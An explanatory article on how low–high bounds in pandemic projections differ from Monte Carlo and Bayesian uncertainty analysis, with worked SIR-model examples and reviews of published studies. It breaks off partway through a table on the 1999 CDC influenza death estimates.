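# Low and high bounds in pandemic projections, and how they differ from full probabilistic analysis

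## What a low–high range is and what a probabilistic analysis adds

When a new infectious disease spreads, governments want to know how many people will fall ill and how many will need a hospital bed. Epidemiologists estimate these numbers with mathematical models, but some of the inputs, such as how easily the infection passes between people, are not well known at the start. A common way to handle this is to run the model once with a low value for the uncertain input and once with a high one, and publish the two results as a range. Another is to give each uncertain input a probability distribution and calculate the resulting distribution of outcomes. Both methods can use the same model and evidence, but the ranges they produce mean different things even though they look alike.

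### How an epidemic model uses its parameters

Many of the models in pandemic planning elaborate on the SIR model of 1927, which sorts a population of $N$ people into the susceptible ($S$), the infectious ($I$) and the recovered ($R$). D'Agostino McGowan, Grantz and Murray (2021), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Infectious Disease Mechanistic Models*, write the change in each group over time as

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\frac{\beta I S}{N}, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\beta I S}{N} - \gamma I, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \gamma I.$$

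New infections depend on the product of $S$ and $I$ because each one requires a susceptible person to meet an infectious person, and in this version everybody is equally likely to meet everybody else. The parameters $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are numbers that the model needs as inputs. $\beta$ is the rate at which an infectious person makes contacts that could pass on the infection, and $\gamma$ is the rate of recovery, so $1/\gamma$ is the average length of the infectious period. Their ratio, $R_0 = \beta/\gamma$, is the basic reproduction number, which is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune and nothing is done to slow the spread.

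With $\beta$ at 0.3 per day and an infectious period of five days, $R_0$ is 1.5 and the epidemic grows. Each infection leaves one fewer susceptible person, so growth slows, and the epidemic shrinks once the susceptible share of the population falls below $1/R_0$, which is two-thirds here. The attack rate is the share of people infected by the end of the epidemic, though some studies count only those who become clinically ill.

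Analysts can't observe $\beta$ directly, but in the first weeks they can see how fast case counts rise. In the SIR model, that growth rate, $\lambda$, equals $\beta - \gamma$, so $R_0 = 1 + \lambda/\gamma$. The model is deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same epidemic. Analysts can therefore represent uncertainty about the inputs only by choosing which inputs to run.

### Two runs

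In a bounded analysis, the analyst chooses a low and a high value for an uncertain parameter, holds everything else at a best estimate, runs the model at each value and reports the two outcomes. The span between the outcomes is a bounded range, and it has no probability attached. *The use of mathematical modeling studies for evidence synthesis and guideline development* (Porgo, Norris and colleagues, 2019), a glossary that grew out of a World Health Organization consultation, uses the term deterministic sensitivity analysis for any exercise in which a parameter takes only a limited number of values. With two uncertain parameters, running every combination of low and high values takes four runs. *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* (Runge, Shea and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an $R_0$ of 2.2 or 3.0 combined with a serial interval (the time from one person's symptoms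 to those of the person they infect) of 3 or 4.5 days.

The meaning of a low–high range depends heavily on where its values come from. Runge and colleagues consider the ends of a published 80 to 95 percent confidence interval reasonable for most purposes and more extreme values suitable for exploring surprises. Where no estimate exists, they accept expert opinion or surveys instead. The link to evidence can be loose, as in the AsiaFluCap Simulator, an influenza planning tool. According to *Development of a resource modelling tool to support decision makers*, its mild scenario uses values from the 2009 pandemic, and its severe scenario is based partly on H5N1 bird flu, assuming the virus would spread like a human strain. The moderate scenario is an average of the two, which does not make it the most likely.

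A reader cannot tell from the range alone whether the upper end has one chance in ten or one in a thousand. The modeller Mike Tildesley told The Independent, for *‘It’s not an exact science’*, that the worst case for England's Omicron wave "might only have had a 1 per cent chance of happening". The problem gets worse with several parameters. Suppose that three independent parameters each have one chance in twenty of exceeding their high value. The chance that all three do is one in 8,000, so a run with everything set high describes a far rarer event than any one parameter exceeding its high value. Varying one parameter at a time errs in the other direction, because it leaves out the joint effect.

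Runs at a low and a high value of $R_0$ can even fail to bracket the result. The number of people ill on a given date may be small when $R_0$ is high, because the epidemic has already peaked and faded by then. The largest number may come from a value in between.

### Thousands of runs

Probabilistic sensitivity analysis comes from health economics. Britain's National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence is among the bodies that recommend it, according to *Economic analyses to support decisions about HPV vaccination*, a guide for analysts. The analyst gives every uncertain parameter a probability distribution, then draws a random value from each and runs the model, repeating these two steps thousands of times. Using repeated random draws to approximate a distribution is called Monte Carlo sampling. The middle 95 percent of the results lie between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

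D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues do this for $R_0$ in the SIR model. They draw the growth rate from between 0.05 and 0.16 per day and the infectious period from between four and six days, with all values in each range equally probable. A million draws give a median $R_0$ of 1.52 and a 95 percent interval from 1.25 to 1.86. Setting both inputs low and then both high would give 1.20 and 1.96. The probabilistic interval is somewhat narrower, but the main gain is knowing where between the ends the results are concentrated.

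That knowledge is only as reliable as the input distributions. The same primer reworks an early estimate for the virus behind Covid-19 by Sanche and colleagues, who used a more detailed model and a growth rate between 0.21 and 0.30 per day. Their median $R_0$ was 5.8, with a 95 percent interval from 4.4 to 7.7. When D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues substituted the slower growth rate of 0.05 to 0.16 that another team had estimated from Wuhan, and changed nothing else, the median fell to 2.3 and the interval to 1.6 to 3.3. Both analyses are fully probabilistic, yet their intervals do not overlap. Taking more draws would not correct a wrong input distribution. It would only reduce the sampling noise, which was already down to about 0.035 in $R_0$ at ten thousand draws.

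Parameters can also depend on one another. Sanche and colleagues kept only those draws in which the latent period (the time between catching the infection and becoming infectious) plus half the infectious period came to seven or eight days, because other combinations would have been inconsistent with the serial interval they assumed. An analyst who ignores such links will include epidemics that the evidence rules out.

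Bayesian inference builds those links from data. It starts from a distribution for each parameter, the prior, and asks how probable the observed cases or deaths would be under each combination of values. Combinations that explain the data well gain weight and the others lose it:

$$p(\text{parameters} \mid \text{data}) \propto p(\text{data} \mid \text{parameters}) \times p(\text{parameters}).$$

The left-hand side is the posterior, the distribution after the update. A 95 percent credible interval taken from it contains the quantity with 95 percent probability, given the model, the prior and the data. Case counts alone may fit both a large epidemic with poor reporting and a smaller one with good reporting. When the data fit both explanations equally well, the choice between them depends largely on the prior.

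Because these intervals have a stated probability, they can be checked against later outcomes. Over many 95 percent intervals, coverage, the share that contain the true value, should be close to 95 percent. A low–high range has no stated probability, so there is no target coverage to compare it with. An outcome outside the range still shows that the bounds were too narrow or the assumptions were wrong.

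### What the spread leaves out

Everything so far concerns parameter uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the values of the inputs. Low and high bounds represent it with a few values, while probabilistic methods use a distribution.

Chance in transmission creates uncertainty even when every parameter is known exactly. One infected traveller may infect nobody or twenty people. In a random version of the SIR model with an $R_0$ of 1.5, an outbreak that begins with a single case dies out by chance with probability $1/R_0$, or two times in three, whereas the deterministic equations show an epidemic every time. Modellers represent chance by replacing the smooth flows with random draws at each time step and repeating the run with the same parameters. They can do this at a low and a high bound as well as within a Monte Carlo analysis, so chance is not a reason to prefer either approach. It matters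 most when cases are few and largely averages out in a big epidemic.

Structural uncertainty, or doubt about the form of the model, is harder for both methods to capture. D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues fed the same input distributions into three models. The SIR model gave a median $R_0$ of 2.8, with a 95 percent interval from 2.0 to 3.9. Adding a latent period raised the median to 5.5 (4.3 to 7.1), and using a more realistic spread of latent and infectious times raised it to 5.8 (4.4 to 7.8). The estimate rises because a latent period delays each round of infection, so a given speed of growth requires more infections per case. An analyst who had used only the SIR model would have published an interval that excludes both of the other medians. Thorén and Gerlee (2024), in *Model uncertainty, the COVID-19 pandemic, and the science-policy interface*, note that confidence intervals are always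 conditional on the choice of model. Analysts can run several models, and a Bayesian can weight them by how well they fit, but the results still cover only the models somebody thought of.

A more detailed model is not necessarily more accurate. Thorén and Gerlee discuss a simulation of individual Swedes, published in April 2020, which projected 90,000 deaths by 1 June if the existing measures continued. About 6,000 people had died by then. They suggest one possible reason: the model used assumptions from fields as different as sociology and hospital logistics, and each added poorly known parameters.

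The last kind is scenario uncertainty, which is doubt about future conditions such as a school closure or a new variant. A scenario is a stated set of assumptions for a model run, and it need not be likely. *Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections*, a 2026 analysis of Bundibugyo virus disease (a relative of Ebola) in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, shows how scenario and model structure can matter far more than other sources of uncertainty. It has three scenarios for January 2027, each with a different assumption about how growth would continue. Two curves that level off lead to about 2,435 cases (95 percent range 2,182 to 2,722) and 3,508 (3,049 to 4,110). If cases kept rising at the recent pace, the total would be about 10,839. The statistical ranges reflect the scatter of past data around each curve and fall far short of covering the gap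 between the curves. Both levelling curves were also already below the 2,073 cases observed on the starting date.

A study can use both bounds and distributions. *Reducing disease burden in an influenza pandemic* combined low, moderate and high pandemic scenarios for Australia with 10,000 randomly sampled parameter sets in each. This gives a median and percentiles for the results within each scenario, but no probability for the scenario itself.

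### Projection and forecast

A forecast predicts what will happen, ideally with probabilities. A projection describes what would happen if certain assumptions held, without predicting whether they will. Usage varies, however. At a workshop recorded in *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, Marc Baguelin of Imperial College London used "projection" only when present conditions continue and "scenario" when they change. Both are projections in the broader sense defined above.

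Runge and colleagues explain that scenarios can be combined into a proper forecast only if they cover the full uncertainty about the influential factors and each is weighted by its probability. A published pair of low and high scenarios usually meets neither condition.

The difference also determines what counts as an error. In its *Epidemiological Modelling Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), the British government called it misleading to compare a scenario without further restrictions with what happened after ministers had imposed some. That is right, and it limits what anyone can learn from a projection that did not come true. But if the scenario's assumptions did hold, the outcome is a fair test of the model and its inputs.

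### Why modellers choose bounds

The most practical reason to use a low–high range is lack of time. During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016, modellers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) usually had a week or less to answer a question, as Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues recall in *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response*. They built a spreadsheet whose inputs a user could easily change. Computing time alone is a weak argument against probabilistic analysis of such a small model, since the primer's million draws take about six lines of code. The slow part is finding a defensible distribution for every input and working out which inputs depend on each other. The HPV guide suggests these difficulties, along with the heavy computation that linked parameters require, as the reason few HPV modellers had adopted probabilistic analysis.

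Bounds are also easier to explain. Meltzer and colleagues found that people outside the field might dismiss a whole model because of a dispute over one assumption. When two runs differ in one number, the audience can see what the disagreement is about and what it would change.

Sometimes modellers have no data from which to build a distribution. In December 2021, British modellers lacked firm evidence of Omicron's severity, so they ran scenarios ranging from as severe as the earlier Delta variant to a tenth as severe. Researchers disagree about whether to invent a distribution in such cases. In health economics, *How Useful Are Early Economic Models?*, a commentary on work by Grutters and colleagues, argues that varying one or two parameters at a time falls short of the recommended standard. Grutters and colleagues had already argued that non-statistical uncertainty is hard to express as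 probabilities. A Bayesian would add that choosing a low and a high value is already a judgement about plausibility, and that a distribution merely makes it explicit. But a distribution requires many more judgements than two endpoints do, and readers may mistake its numerical precision for evidence.

The remaining reason for omitting probabilities is political. If a minister is deciding whether to close schools, giving a probability of closure would mean predicting the minister's own decision, so modellers show the epidemic with and without closure. Bradley and Roussos, in *Following the Science*, describe a similar division of labour in Britain, where scientists advise and politicians decide. But this reason applies only to what politicians control, so it does not justify omitting probabilities for the severity of a virus. Bradley and Roussos suspect that the British modellers withheld probabilities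 mainly because they did not know enough to state them with confidence. They criticise the government more sharply for then basing its decisions on a single "reasonable worst case", a bad outcome that is unlikely but possible, which discarded even the information in the range.

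## One small epidemic analysed with bounds, Monte Carlo and Bayesian inference

An imaginary epidemic makes the differences between the methods easy to calculate. One infectious person arrives in a country of 60 million people where nobody is immune, and the infection spreads exactly as the SIR model describes. The infectious period, $D$, averages 6.5 days. Studies from other countries put $R_0$ between 2.0 and 2.6, and at first $R_0$ is the only unknown.

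### The same two runs give a narrow range and a wide one

The health ministry might begin by asking how many people will eventually catch the infection. In the SIR model, the attack rate over the whole epidemic, $z$, solves

$$z = 1 - e^{-R_0 z}.$$

Over the course of the epidemic, each person has on average $R_0 z$ contacts that could infect them, and $e^{-R_0 z}$ is the chance of escaping all of them. An $R_0$ of 2.0 gives an attack rate of 80 percent, or 48 million people, and an $R_0$ of 2.6 gives 90 percent, or 54 million. The infectious period $D$ does not appear in the equation, so a wrong value for it would not change the answer.

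Suppose the ministry also wants to know how many people will be infectious on day 60. While nearly everybody is still susceptible, the number grows exponentially from the first case:

$$I(t) = e^{(R_0 - 1)t/D}.$$

On day 60 this comes to about 10,000 people if $R_0$ is 2.0 and 2.6 million if it is 2.6. The formula ignores the fall in the number of susceptible people, but that matters little here. The full model lowers the upper figure to about 2.3 million and leaves the lower one almost unchanged.

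The same uncertainty about $R_0$ produces a high attack rate only about an eighth above the low one, but early in the epidemic the high run reaches about 250 times the low one. The attack rates are close because both epidemics come near the ceiling of 100 percent. Early growth has no such ceiling, so the ratio between the two runs, which is only 16 on day 30, increases every day. A ministry that saw only the attack rates would conclude that $R_0$ was known well enough, which would be badly wrong for planning the first two months.

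### A distribution on $R_0$

Now let the analyst treat every value of $R_0$ between 2.0 and 2.6 as equally probable. With one uncertain input and such a simple formula, an integral gives the average number infectious on day 60 that Monte Carlo draws would approach:

$$\frac{1}{0.6}\int_{2.0}^{2.6} e^{(R_0-1)\,60/6.5}\, dR_0 \approx 467{,}000.$$

The midpoint of the range, an $R_0$ of 2.3, gives 163,000. The average outcome is therefore almost three times the outcome at the average $R_0$. This is because each step of 0.1 in $R_0$ multiplies the day-60 number by about 2.5 instead of adding a fixed amount. Raising $R_0$ from 2.3 to 2.4 adds 247,000 people, while lowering it to 2.2 removes only 98,000, so values above the midpoint raise the average more than values equally far below reduce it. The highest tenth of the $R_0$ values accounts for 43 percent of the average.

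Although the average is 467,000 infections, half of the draws fall below 163,000 and only 31 percent exceed the average. If the cost of the epidemic rises in proportion to infections, a planner setting a budget needs the average. Someone who wants a figure as likely to be too high as too low needs the median. Here, a central run at the best-guess $R_0$ happens to give the median, so an analyst who presents it as the average outcome will understate the epidemic.

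The distribution hardly narrows the range given by the bounds. The middle 95 percent of outcomes still runs from about 12,000 to 2.3 million by the exponential formula. Unlike the bounds, the distribution shows how likely outcomes within the range are. Under the uniform distribution, for example, there is a 17 percent chance that more than a million people will be infectious on day 60.

In *Modeling the Heterogeneity in COVID-19's Reproductive Number* (2020), the statisticians Claire Donnat and Susan Holmes warn that using an average $R_0$ can make predictions much less accurate, because new cases depend exponentially on the earlier course of the epidemic. They estimated a separate distribution for each of 18 countries, states and territories. Values ranged from 4.1 to 5.1 for New York and from 0.9 to 1.5 for Hong Kong, according to Stanford University's *Stanford statisticians*, whereas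 a British team had applied a single value of 2.4 to both Britain and the United States. Much of that spread is real variation between places. The uniform distribution in the worked example instead expresses ignorance about one fixed number. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but better data would reduce only the ignorance, not the variation between places.

### How much of the distribution a range covers

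If the low and high inputs are the 5th and 95th percentiles, the resulting range is a 90 percent interval for the output when only one input is uncertain and the output rises or falls steadily with it. With several uncertain inputs, it generally isn't.

Take an output that is the sum of four independent contributions, each normally distributed with the same standard deviation, $\sigma$. Variances add, so the standard deviation of the total is $2\sigma$. The 5th and 95th percentiles of each contribution lie $1.645\sigma$ below and above its average. An analyst who moves one contribution between those percentiles and leaves the other three at their averages therefore moves the total by $1.645\sigma$ each way, which is only 0.82 of its standard deviation. That range contains 59 percent of outcomes. The same calculation for other choices gives:

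| Contributions moved together | Reach each way, in standard deviations of the total | Share of outcomes covered |
|---|---|---|
| One of four | 0.82 | 59% |
| Two of four | 1.64 | 90% |
| All four | 3.29 | 99.9% |
| One of ten | 0.52 | 40% |

All four rows use the same percentiles for the inputs. Moving two contributions covers 90 percent of outcomes only because there are four contributions of equal size. If a single contribution accounted for 80 percent of the variance, moving it alone would cover 86 percent of outcomes. An analyst needs to know each contribution's share of the variance to say what a range covers, and estimating those shares (as researchers later did for Imperial College's Covid-19 model) takes a probabilistic analysis.

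If the four contributions instead always rise and fall together, moving all of them to their bounds covers exactly 90 percent, and moving just one covers 32 percent. A high–high run, which is extreme when the inputs are independent, is a fairly ordinary bad case when they share a cause.

The table also qualifies the earlier point about combining extreme values. Four independent contributions all exceed their 95th percentiles only once in 160,000 times. Their total exceeds the sum of those percentiles about once in 2,000 times, because it can get that high in other ways, for example with two contributions further out and two closer to average. A result is therefore less rare than the combination of high inputs used to calculate it, although one in 2,000 is still far rarer than most readers would guess from four "high" values.

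Epidemic models tend to multiply their inputs. For example, the number of deaths is the population times the attack rate times the fatality rate. The table still applies if the logarithms of the inputs are normally distributed, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. If the model is nonlinear in other ways, no such table exists, and the only way to find how much of the distribution a low–high range contains is to do a full set of runs.

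### When the endpoints miss the middle

All the outputs so far have risen steadily with $R_0$, so two runs could bracket everything in between. This does not hold for the number of people infectious on a late date, for which the full SIR model of the country of 60 million gives the following results.

| $R_0$ | Attack rate | Infectious at the peak | Day of the peak | Infectious on day 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
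| 2.0 | 80% | 9.2 million | 116 | 3.6 million |
| 2.3 | 86% | 12.2 million | 91 | 8.4 million |
| 2.6 | 90% | 14.9 million | 75 | 1.8 million |

The low and high curves cross around day 97, so by day 100 the "high" run gives the smaller number. A ministry that asked about day 100 would receive a range of 1.8 to 3.6 million, although an $R_0$ in the middle of the analyst's range gives 8.4 million. A few more runs at intermediate values would reveal this, and a Monte Carlo analysis includes such runs automatically. Bounds work well for the height of the peak, which rises steadily with $R_0$. The analyst has to check how each output changes with $R_0$ before relying on two runs.

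Crossing curves also cause problems in Monte Carlo analyses. Modellers usually summarise thousands of simulated epidemics one date at a time. They rank that day's values, mark the percentiles, and join the marks into a band. *Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles* (Juul, Græsbøll and colleagues, 2020) shows why this band understates the peaks. In its invented example, the leaders of an island of a million people know everything about a virus except when it will arrive. Every simulated epidemic has the same shape and peaks at more than 4,000 cases, but the peaks fall on different dates. On any one date, most of the curves are well below their peaks, so the date-by-date summary leads the islanders to prepare for a peak of 2,000 to 3,000 cases.

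The effect was also large in simulations made for the Danish government in 2020. One set of 500 curves projected daily hospital admissions from May to October if Danes stopped social distancing. If the curves had never crossed, a quarter of their peaks would have been above the 75th percentile for their date. Juul and colleagues found that 67 percent were. The figure was 54 percent under a moderate assumption about distancing and 38 percent under a favourable one. A planner who used the 75th percentile curve as a high estimate of peak demand would have been too optimistic in all three sets, even though the simulations were sound.

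Juul and colleagues suggest ranking whole curves instead. In one version, the analyst repeatedly picks 50 curves at random, draws the envelope around them and gives a point to every curve that stays inside it throughout. The half of the curves with the most points then forms the central band. The analyst can also skip the band and count the simulations in which something bad happens. In the Danish set, less than 1 percent of simulations had at least 400 admissions a day for 40 days running. The hospital can answer its question directly from this count. Ranking depends on what the analyst treats as central, and different rules gave visibly different bands from the same curves. Juul and colleagues leave open which rule is best.

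### Updating on the observed growth

Suppose next that the analyst isn't sure about the infectious period either and allows anything from 5 to 8 days. Then the first weeks of case counts arrive, and they show the epidemic growing by 0.2 a day, so that cases double every $\ln 2/0.2$, or 3.5, days. The SIR formula for the growth rate then gives

$$R_0 = 1 + 0.2D.$$

An infectious period of 5 days now requires an $R_0$ of 2.0, and a period of 8 days requires 2.6. The individual ranges are unchanged, but each value of $D$ now goes with only one value of $R_0$. An analyst who ignores this link and combines the endpoints freely will run an $R_0$ of 2.6 with a 5-day period, for a doubling time of 2.2 days, and an $R_0$ of 2.0 with an 8-day period, for a doubling time of 5.5 days. Neither resembles the epidemic already observed. By day 60, the exponential formula gives 218 million infectious people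 for the first combination, which is several times the population, and 1,800 for the second.

Monte Carlo sampling alone does not fix this. If the analyst draws $R_0$ and $D$ independently from uniform distributions over their ranges, about six in ten draws will give a growth rate that differs from the observed one by more than 10 percent.

Bayesian inference does repair it. If the case counts determine the growth rate with a standard error of 0.01 a day, the weight of each pair of values is proportional to

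$$\exp\!\left[-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{(R_0-1)/D - 0.2}{0.01}\right)^{2}\right].$$

The pairs (2.0, 5 days), (2.3, 6.5 days) and (2.6, 8 days) all match the observed growth exactly and get the maximum weight of 1. The mismatched pair with a doubling time of 2.2 days is 12 standard errors away, so its weight is practically zero. Almost all of the posterior lies in a thin strip along the line $R_0 = 1 + 0.2D$. On day 60, the epidemics in that strip have roughly 50,000 to 500,000 infectious people, instead of 1,800 to 218 million.

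Yet the posterior for $R_0$ alone still runs from about 2.0 to 2.6, with an average close to 2.3. The data barely narrow down where on the line the true values lie, and this matters later in the epidemic. With an $R_0$ of 2.0 and a 5-day infectious period, the epidemic peaks on day 89 with 9.2 million people infectious, while with 2.6 and 8 days it peaks on day 92 with 14.9 million. The two curves look the same for weeks, and only outside information about the infectious period can separate them.

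*Post-death Transmission of Ebola* (2014) has a similar demonstration with slower growth of 1/28 a day. Infectious periods of 14, 28 and 42 days fit the same synthetic early data equally well if $R_0$ is 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 respectively. The SIR attack rates for those values are 58, 80 and 89 percent. A longer infectious period requires a higher $R_0$ because there are fewer rounds of infection in a given time, so each round has to produce more cases to achieve the same growth.

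An analyst who notices the link between $R_0$ and the serial interval doesn't need Bayesian inference here. Two runs, one with an $R_0$ of 2.0 and a serial interval of 5 days and the other with 2.6 and 8 days, would match the observed growth and show the full difference in peak height, leaving out only the statistical noise in the growth rate. Choosing such a pair is easy with two parameters and one equation, but it gets difficult with ten parameters or when the trade-off is less obvious, as it was between Omicron's contagiousness and its ability to evade immunity in England. The four-run design described earlier pairs every $R_0$ with every serial interval, so its runs cannot all match a growth rate that is already known.

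Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models*, conclude from a mathematical analysis that inferring the parameters accurately from noisy counts well before the peak is problematic. Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, found similar limits in simulations. They generated artificial epidemics with known parameters, added noise to the case counts 500 times for each setting and tried to recover the parameters from the first part of each series. Early growth was enough to estimate the transmission rate $\beta$ when they fixed the recovery rate $\gamma$ at its true value. When they had to estimate both, the intervals widened, especially for $\gamma$. Adding a latent period made the estimates more uncertain, and the upper end of the interval for the recovery rate was often at least ten times the lower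 end until the data included later phases of the epidemic.

Some features of the curve are easier to learn than the parameters. In *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time* (2023), the initial growth rate and the height and timing of the peak became on average more than 20 times more probable once the data were taken into account. However, that improvement came by the time the outbreak peaked, too late to prepare hospitals for it. Extra kinds of data can help sooner. Karami and colleagues got much better estimates of the progression and recovery rates when they also had data on how many people were infectious and how many had recovered.

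They also found that intervals from short, noisy series could be fairly narrow and still miss the true value.

### When the formula is also uncertain

The equation $R_0 = 1 + 0.2D$ depends on the SIR model's assumption that people recover at a constant rate, which makes infectious periods vary a great deal from person to person. Park, Bolker and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling early-outbreak estimates of the basic reproductive number and its uncertainty*, use a more general formula based on the generation interval, the time between a person's infection and the infections that person goes on to cause:

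$$R_0 = (1 + \kappa r \bar{G})^{1/\kappa}.$$

Here $r$ is the growth rate (0.2 in the example), $\bar{G}$ is the mean generation interval, which in the SIR model equals $D$, and $\kappa$ measures how much the intervals vary. Setting $\kappa$ to 1 gives the SIR relationship and, with a mean of 6.5 days, an $R_0$ of 2.3. Halving $\kappa$ raises $R_0$ to 2.7. As $\kappa$ approaches zero, so that every interval has the same length, the formula becomes $e^{r\bar{G}}$ and gives 3.7. *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics*, a study of two mosquito-borne viruses in the Netherlands, uses this exponential form. In the worked example, changing $\kappa$ from 1 to 0 with the same growth rate and mean interval would raise the attack rate from 86 to 97 percent, which is outside the analyst's original range.

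Early Covid-19 estimates show how this can go wrong. Park and colleagues compared seven analyses that appeared between 23 and 26 January 2020, none of which allowed for uncertainty in $\kappa$. One of them, by Majumder and Mandl, in effect gave a bounded range. It used a single growth rate, assumed generation intervals of fixed length and varied that length from 6 to 10 days, which gave an $R_0$ of 2.0 to 3.1. When Park and colleagues used a growth rate that reflected all seven studies and included its uncertainty, the range became 2.3 to 8.8, so most of the uncertainty came from the growth rate, which the original calculation had held fixed.

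Statistical intervals can also be too narrow. Read and colleagues first estimated an $R_0$ of 3.8, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 3.6 to 4.0. Days later, on 28 January, they revised the estimate to 3.1, which lies outside the first interval. The new interval was 2.4 to 4.1. The pooled estimate from all seven studies was 3.0 (2.1 to 4.6), with an interval wider than all but one of the individual studies' intervals. Even this may be too narrow, because the studies relied on much of the same data and the pooling treated them as independent.

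Park and colleagues also warn that the danger grows as an epidemic continues. More cases make the growth rate estimate more precise, so an analyst who samples only the growth rate will get an ever narrower interval for $R_0$, even though the neglected uncertainty about generation intervals does not shrink.

Fixing some inputs while sampling others remains common, partly because it keeps the code short. In *Simulate Pandemic Scenarios with Uncertainty*, a worked example for analysts, Kucharski (2025) estimates the reproduction number from influenza cases at a Pennsylvania school in 2009, draws 100 values from a normal distribution and runs an epidemic model with each. The infectious period is fixed at 7 days, but the serial interval used to estimate the reproduction number averages about 2.5 days, so the simulated epidemics will grow more slowly than the school outbreak did. That is acceptable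 for teaching, but an analyst making a real projection would want to compare the simulated growth with the observed growth before publishing the interval.

### Distributions with little evidence behind them

The uniform distribution on $R_0$ was also a choice, and the studies that supplied the range did not justify it. Suppose the analyst thinks values near 2.3 are more plausible and uses a triangular distribution that peaks at 2.3 and falls to zero at 2.0 and 2.6. The average number infectious on day 60 drops from 467,000 to 297,000, and the chance of more than a million drops from 17 to 6 percent. The bounds and the midpoint stay the same, and the bounds give neither the average nor the probability.

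The uniform distribution isn't a neutral way to express ignorance either. If every infectious period from 5 to 8 days is equally probable, there is a 50 percent chance that it exceeds 6.5 days. Another analyst with the same two endpoints might express the range as a recovery rate of 0.125 to 0.2 a day and make every *rate* equally probable, which lowers that chance to 38 percent.

Ferson (1996), in *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, made this objection with a simpler problem. He asked a mailing list of risk analysts for the product of two numbers, one between 0.2 and 0.4 and the other between 0.3 and 0.5, with nothing else known about either. About two-thirds of the 55 who replied gave only the range 0.06 to 0.2. Nearly a third recommended a probabilistic method, mostly Monte Carlo with uniform distributions, which makes a product near the middle much more probable than one near the ends.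 Ferson objected that nothing in the problem supports that concentration. A risk analyst who relies on it may badly underestimate how often extreme values occur.

His objection is strongest for quantities that vary, such as people's exposure to a pollutant, where a probability describes how often something happens. He allowed that a uniform distribution may be reasonable for a single unknown number, and $R_0$ for one virus in one population is close to being one. A Bayesian could accept his example and still use the uniform distribution on $R_0$ to express a belief. The 17 percent would then describe the analyst's opinion, which someone with a different opinion could fairly reject.

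Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya describe a method between bounding and full probabilistic analysis in *Whereof one cannot speak*. It calculates the highest and lowest probabilities consistent with what the analyst knows. If the analyst knows only that $R_0$ is between 2.0 and 2.6, the probability of more than a million infectious people on day 60 could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. If the analyst also knows that the distribution of $R_0$ has an average of 2.3, the probability is at most 60 percent, because the average would be higher if a larger share of the values were high enough to produce that many infectious people. If the analyst knows that the median, rather than the average, is 2.3, the probability is at most 50 percent. These limits are wide, but they show how much of the 17 percent came from evidence and how much from the assumed shape of the distribution.

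The dependence between inputs needs the same care as their individual distributions. In another of Ferson's examples, the analyst knows the distributions of two inputs exactly but not how they are related. If the inputs are independent, their product exceeds a danger level 6.5 percent of the time. Without that assumption, the probability could be anywhere from 0 to 25 percent. A measured correlation would not fully determine this probability, since many joint distributions have the same correlation. Software that assumes independence by default can therefore understate a risk without warning the user.

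In *Dual-Model Framework for CHIKV Transmission Modeling*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2025) fitted two versions of an epidemic model to daily cases from the 2025 chikungunya outbreak in Foshan, China. One version used differential equations, and the other used a Petri net, which treats infection and recovery as discrete events. To get confidence intervals for the reproduction number, they drew 1,000 values of the transmission rate from a normal distribution around its best fit and kept every other parameter fixed. They set the standard deviation at 5 percent of the best-fit value instead of estimating it from the data, so the width of the intervals reflects that assumption.

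In the Petri-net model the reproduction number is proportional to the transmission rate, so its interval can be calculated without running a simulation. The middle 95 percent of a normal distribution extends 1.96 standard deviations each way, which is just under 10 percent when the standard deviation is 5 percent. The model's intervals do extend about 10 percent either side of the estimate in every phase of the outbreak. The interval was 12.59 to 15.30 around an estimate of 13.90 at the start, and 0.053 to 0.065 around 0.059 after the mosquito clearance campaign. Its relative width would have been the same however many cases the series contained.

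Liu and colleagues nevertheless take the Petri net's narrower intervals as a sign that discrete-event modelling reduces parameter uncertainty. Their intervals for the differential equations are much wider (11.30 to 20.82 at the start), and a 5 percent standard deviation on the transmission rate alone could not produce that width. Their sensitivity analysis attributed 97 percent of the variation in $R_0$ to the recovery rate, one of the parameters the interval calculation held fixed. Both versions of the model projected more than 7,800 total cases, against 4,806 observed.

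## The 1999 estimate of deaths in a future US influenza pandemic

In 1999, Meltzer, Cox and Fukuda of the CDC projected in *The Economic Impact of Pandemic Influenza in the United States* that the next influenza pandemic would kill 89,000 to 207,000 Americans if there were no large-scale vaccination. They ran their model at several fixed attack rates and used Monte Carlo sampling to draw the death rates from probability distributions, so the range is not simply the result of a low run and a high run.

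### Fixed attack rates and sampled death rates

The attack rate in this study is the share of the population who become ill enough to disrupt their work or daily life. Meltzer and colleagues set it at 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35 percent. They divided the cases among six groups, made up of three age bands that each split into people at high risk (those with a medical condition that makes complications more likely) and everyone else. The number of deaths is then

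$$\text{deaths} = N a \sum_g s_g d_g,$$

where $N$ is the population (265 million), $a$ is the attack rate, $s_g$ is the share of cases in group $g$ and $d_g$ is the number of deaths per case in that group.

In each run, the computer drew a new death rate for every group from a probability distribution. The distribution was uniform where the researchers had only a low and a high value, and triangular where they also had a most likely one. For high-risk adults aged 20 to 64, it was uniform between 0.8 and 24.9 deaths per 1,000 cases. For other adults of that age, it was triangular, running from 0.21 to 0.41 with a peak at 0.31.

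The calculation takes the attack rate as an input, whereas the SIR model calculates it from $R_0$. Because it does not model transmission, it cannot show when an epidemic would peak. It also counts only the illness that vaccination prevents in the people vaccinated, not the infections they would have passed on, so it probably understates the value of a vaccine.

### The headline range omits the sampling

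The results for deaths at the lowest and highest attack rates were as follows.

| Deaths | 15% attack rate | 35% attack rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest run | 44,000 | 102,000 |
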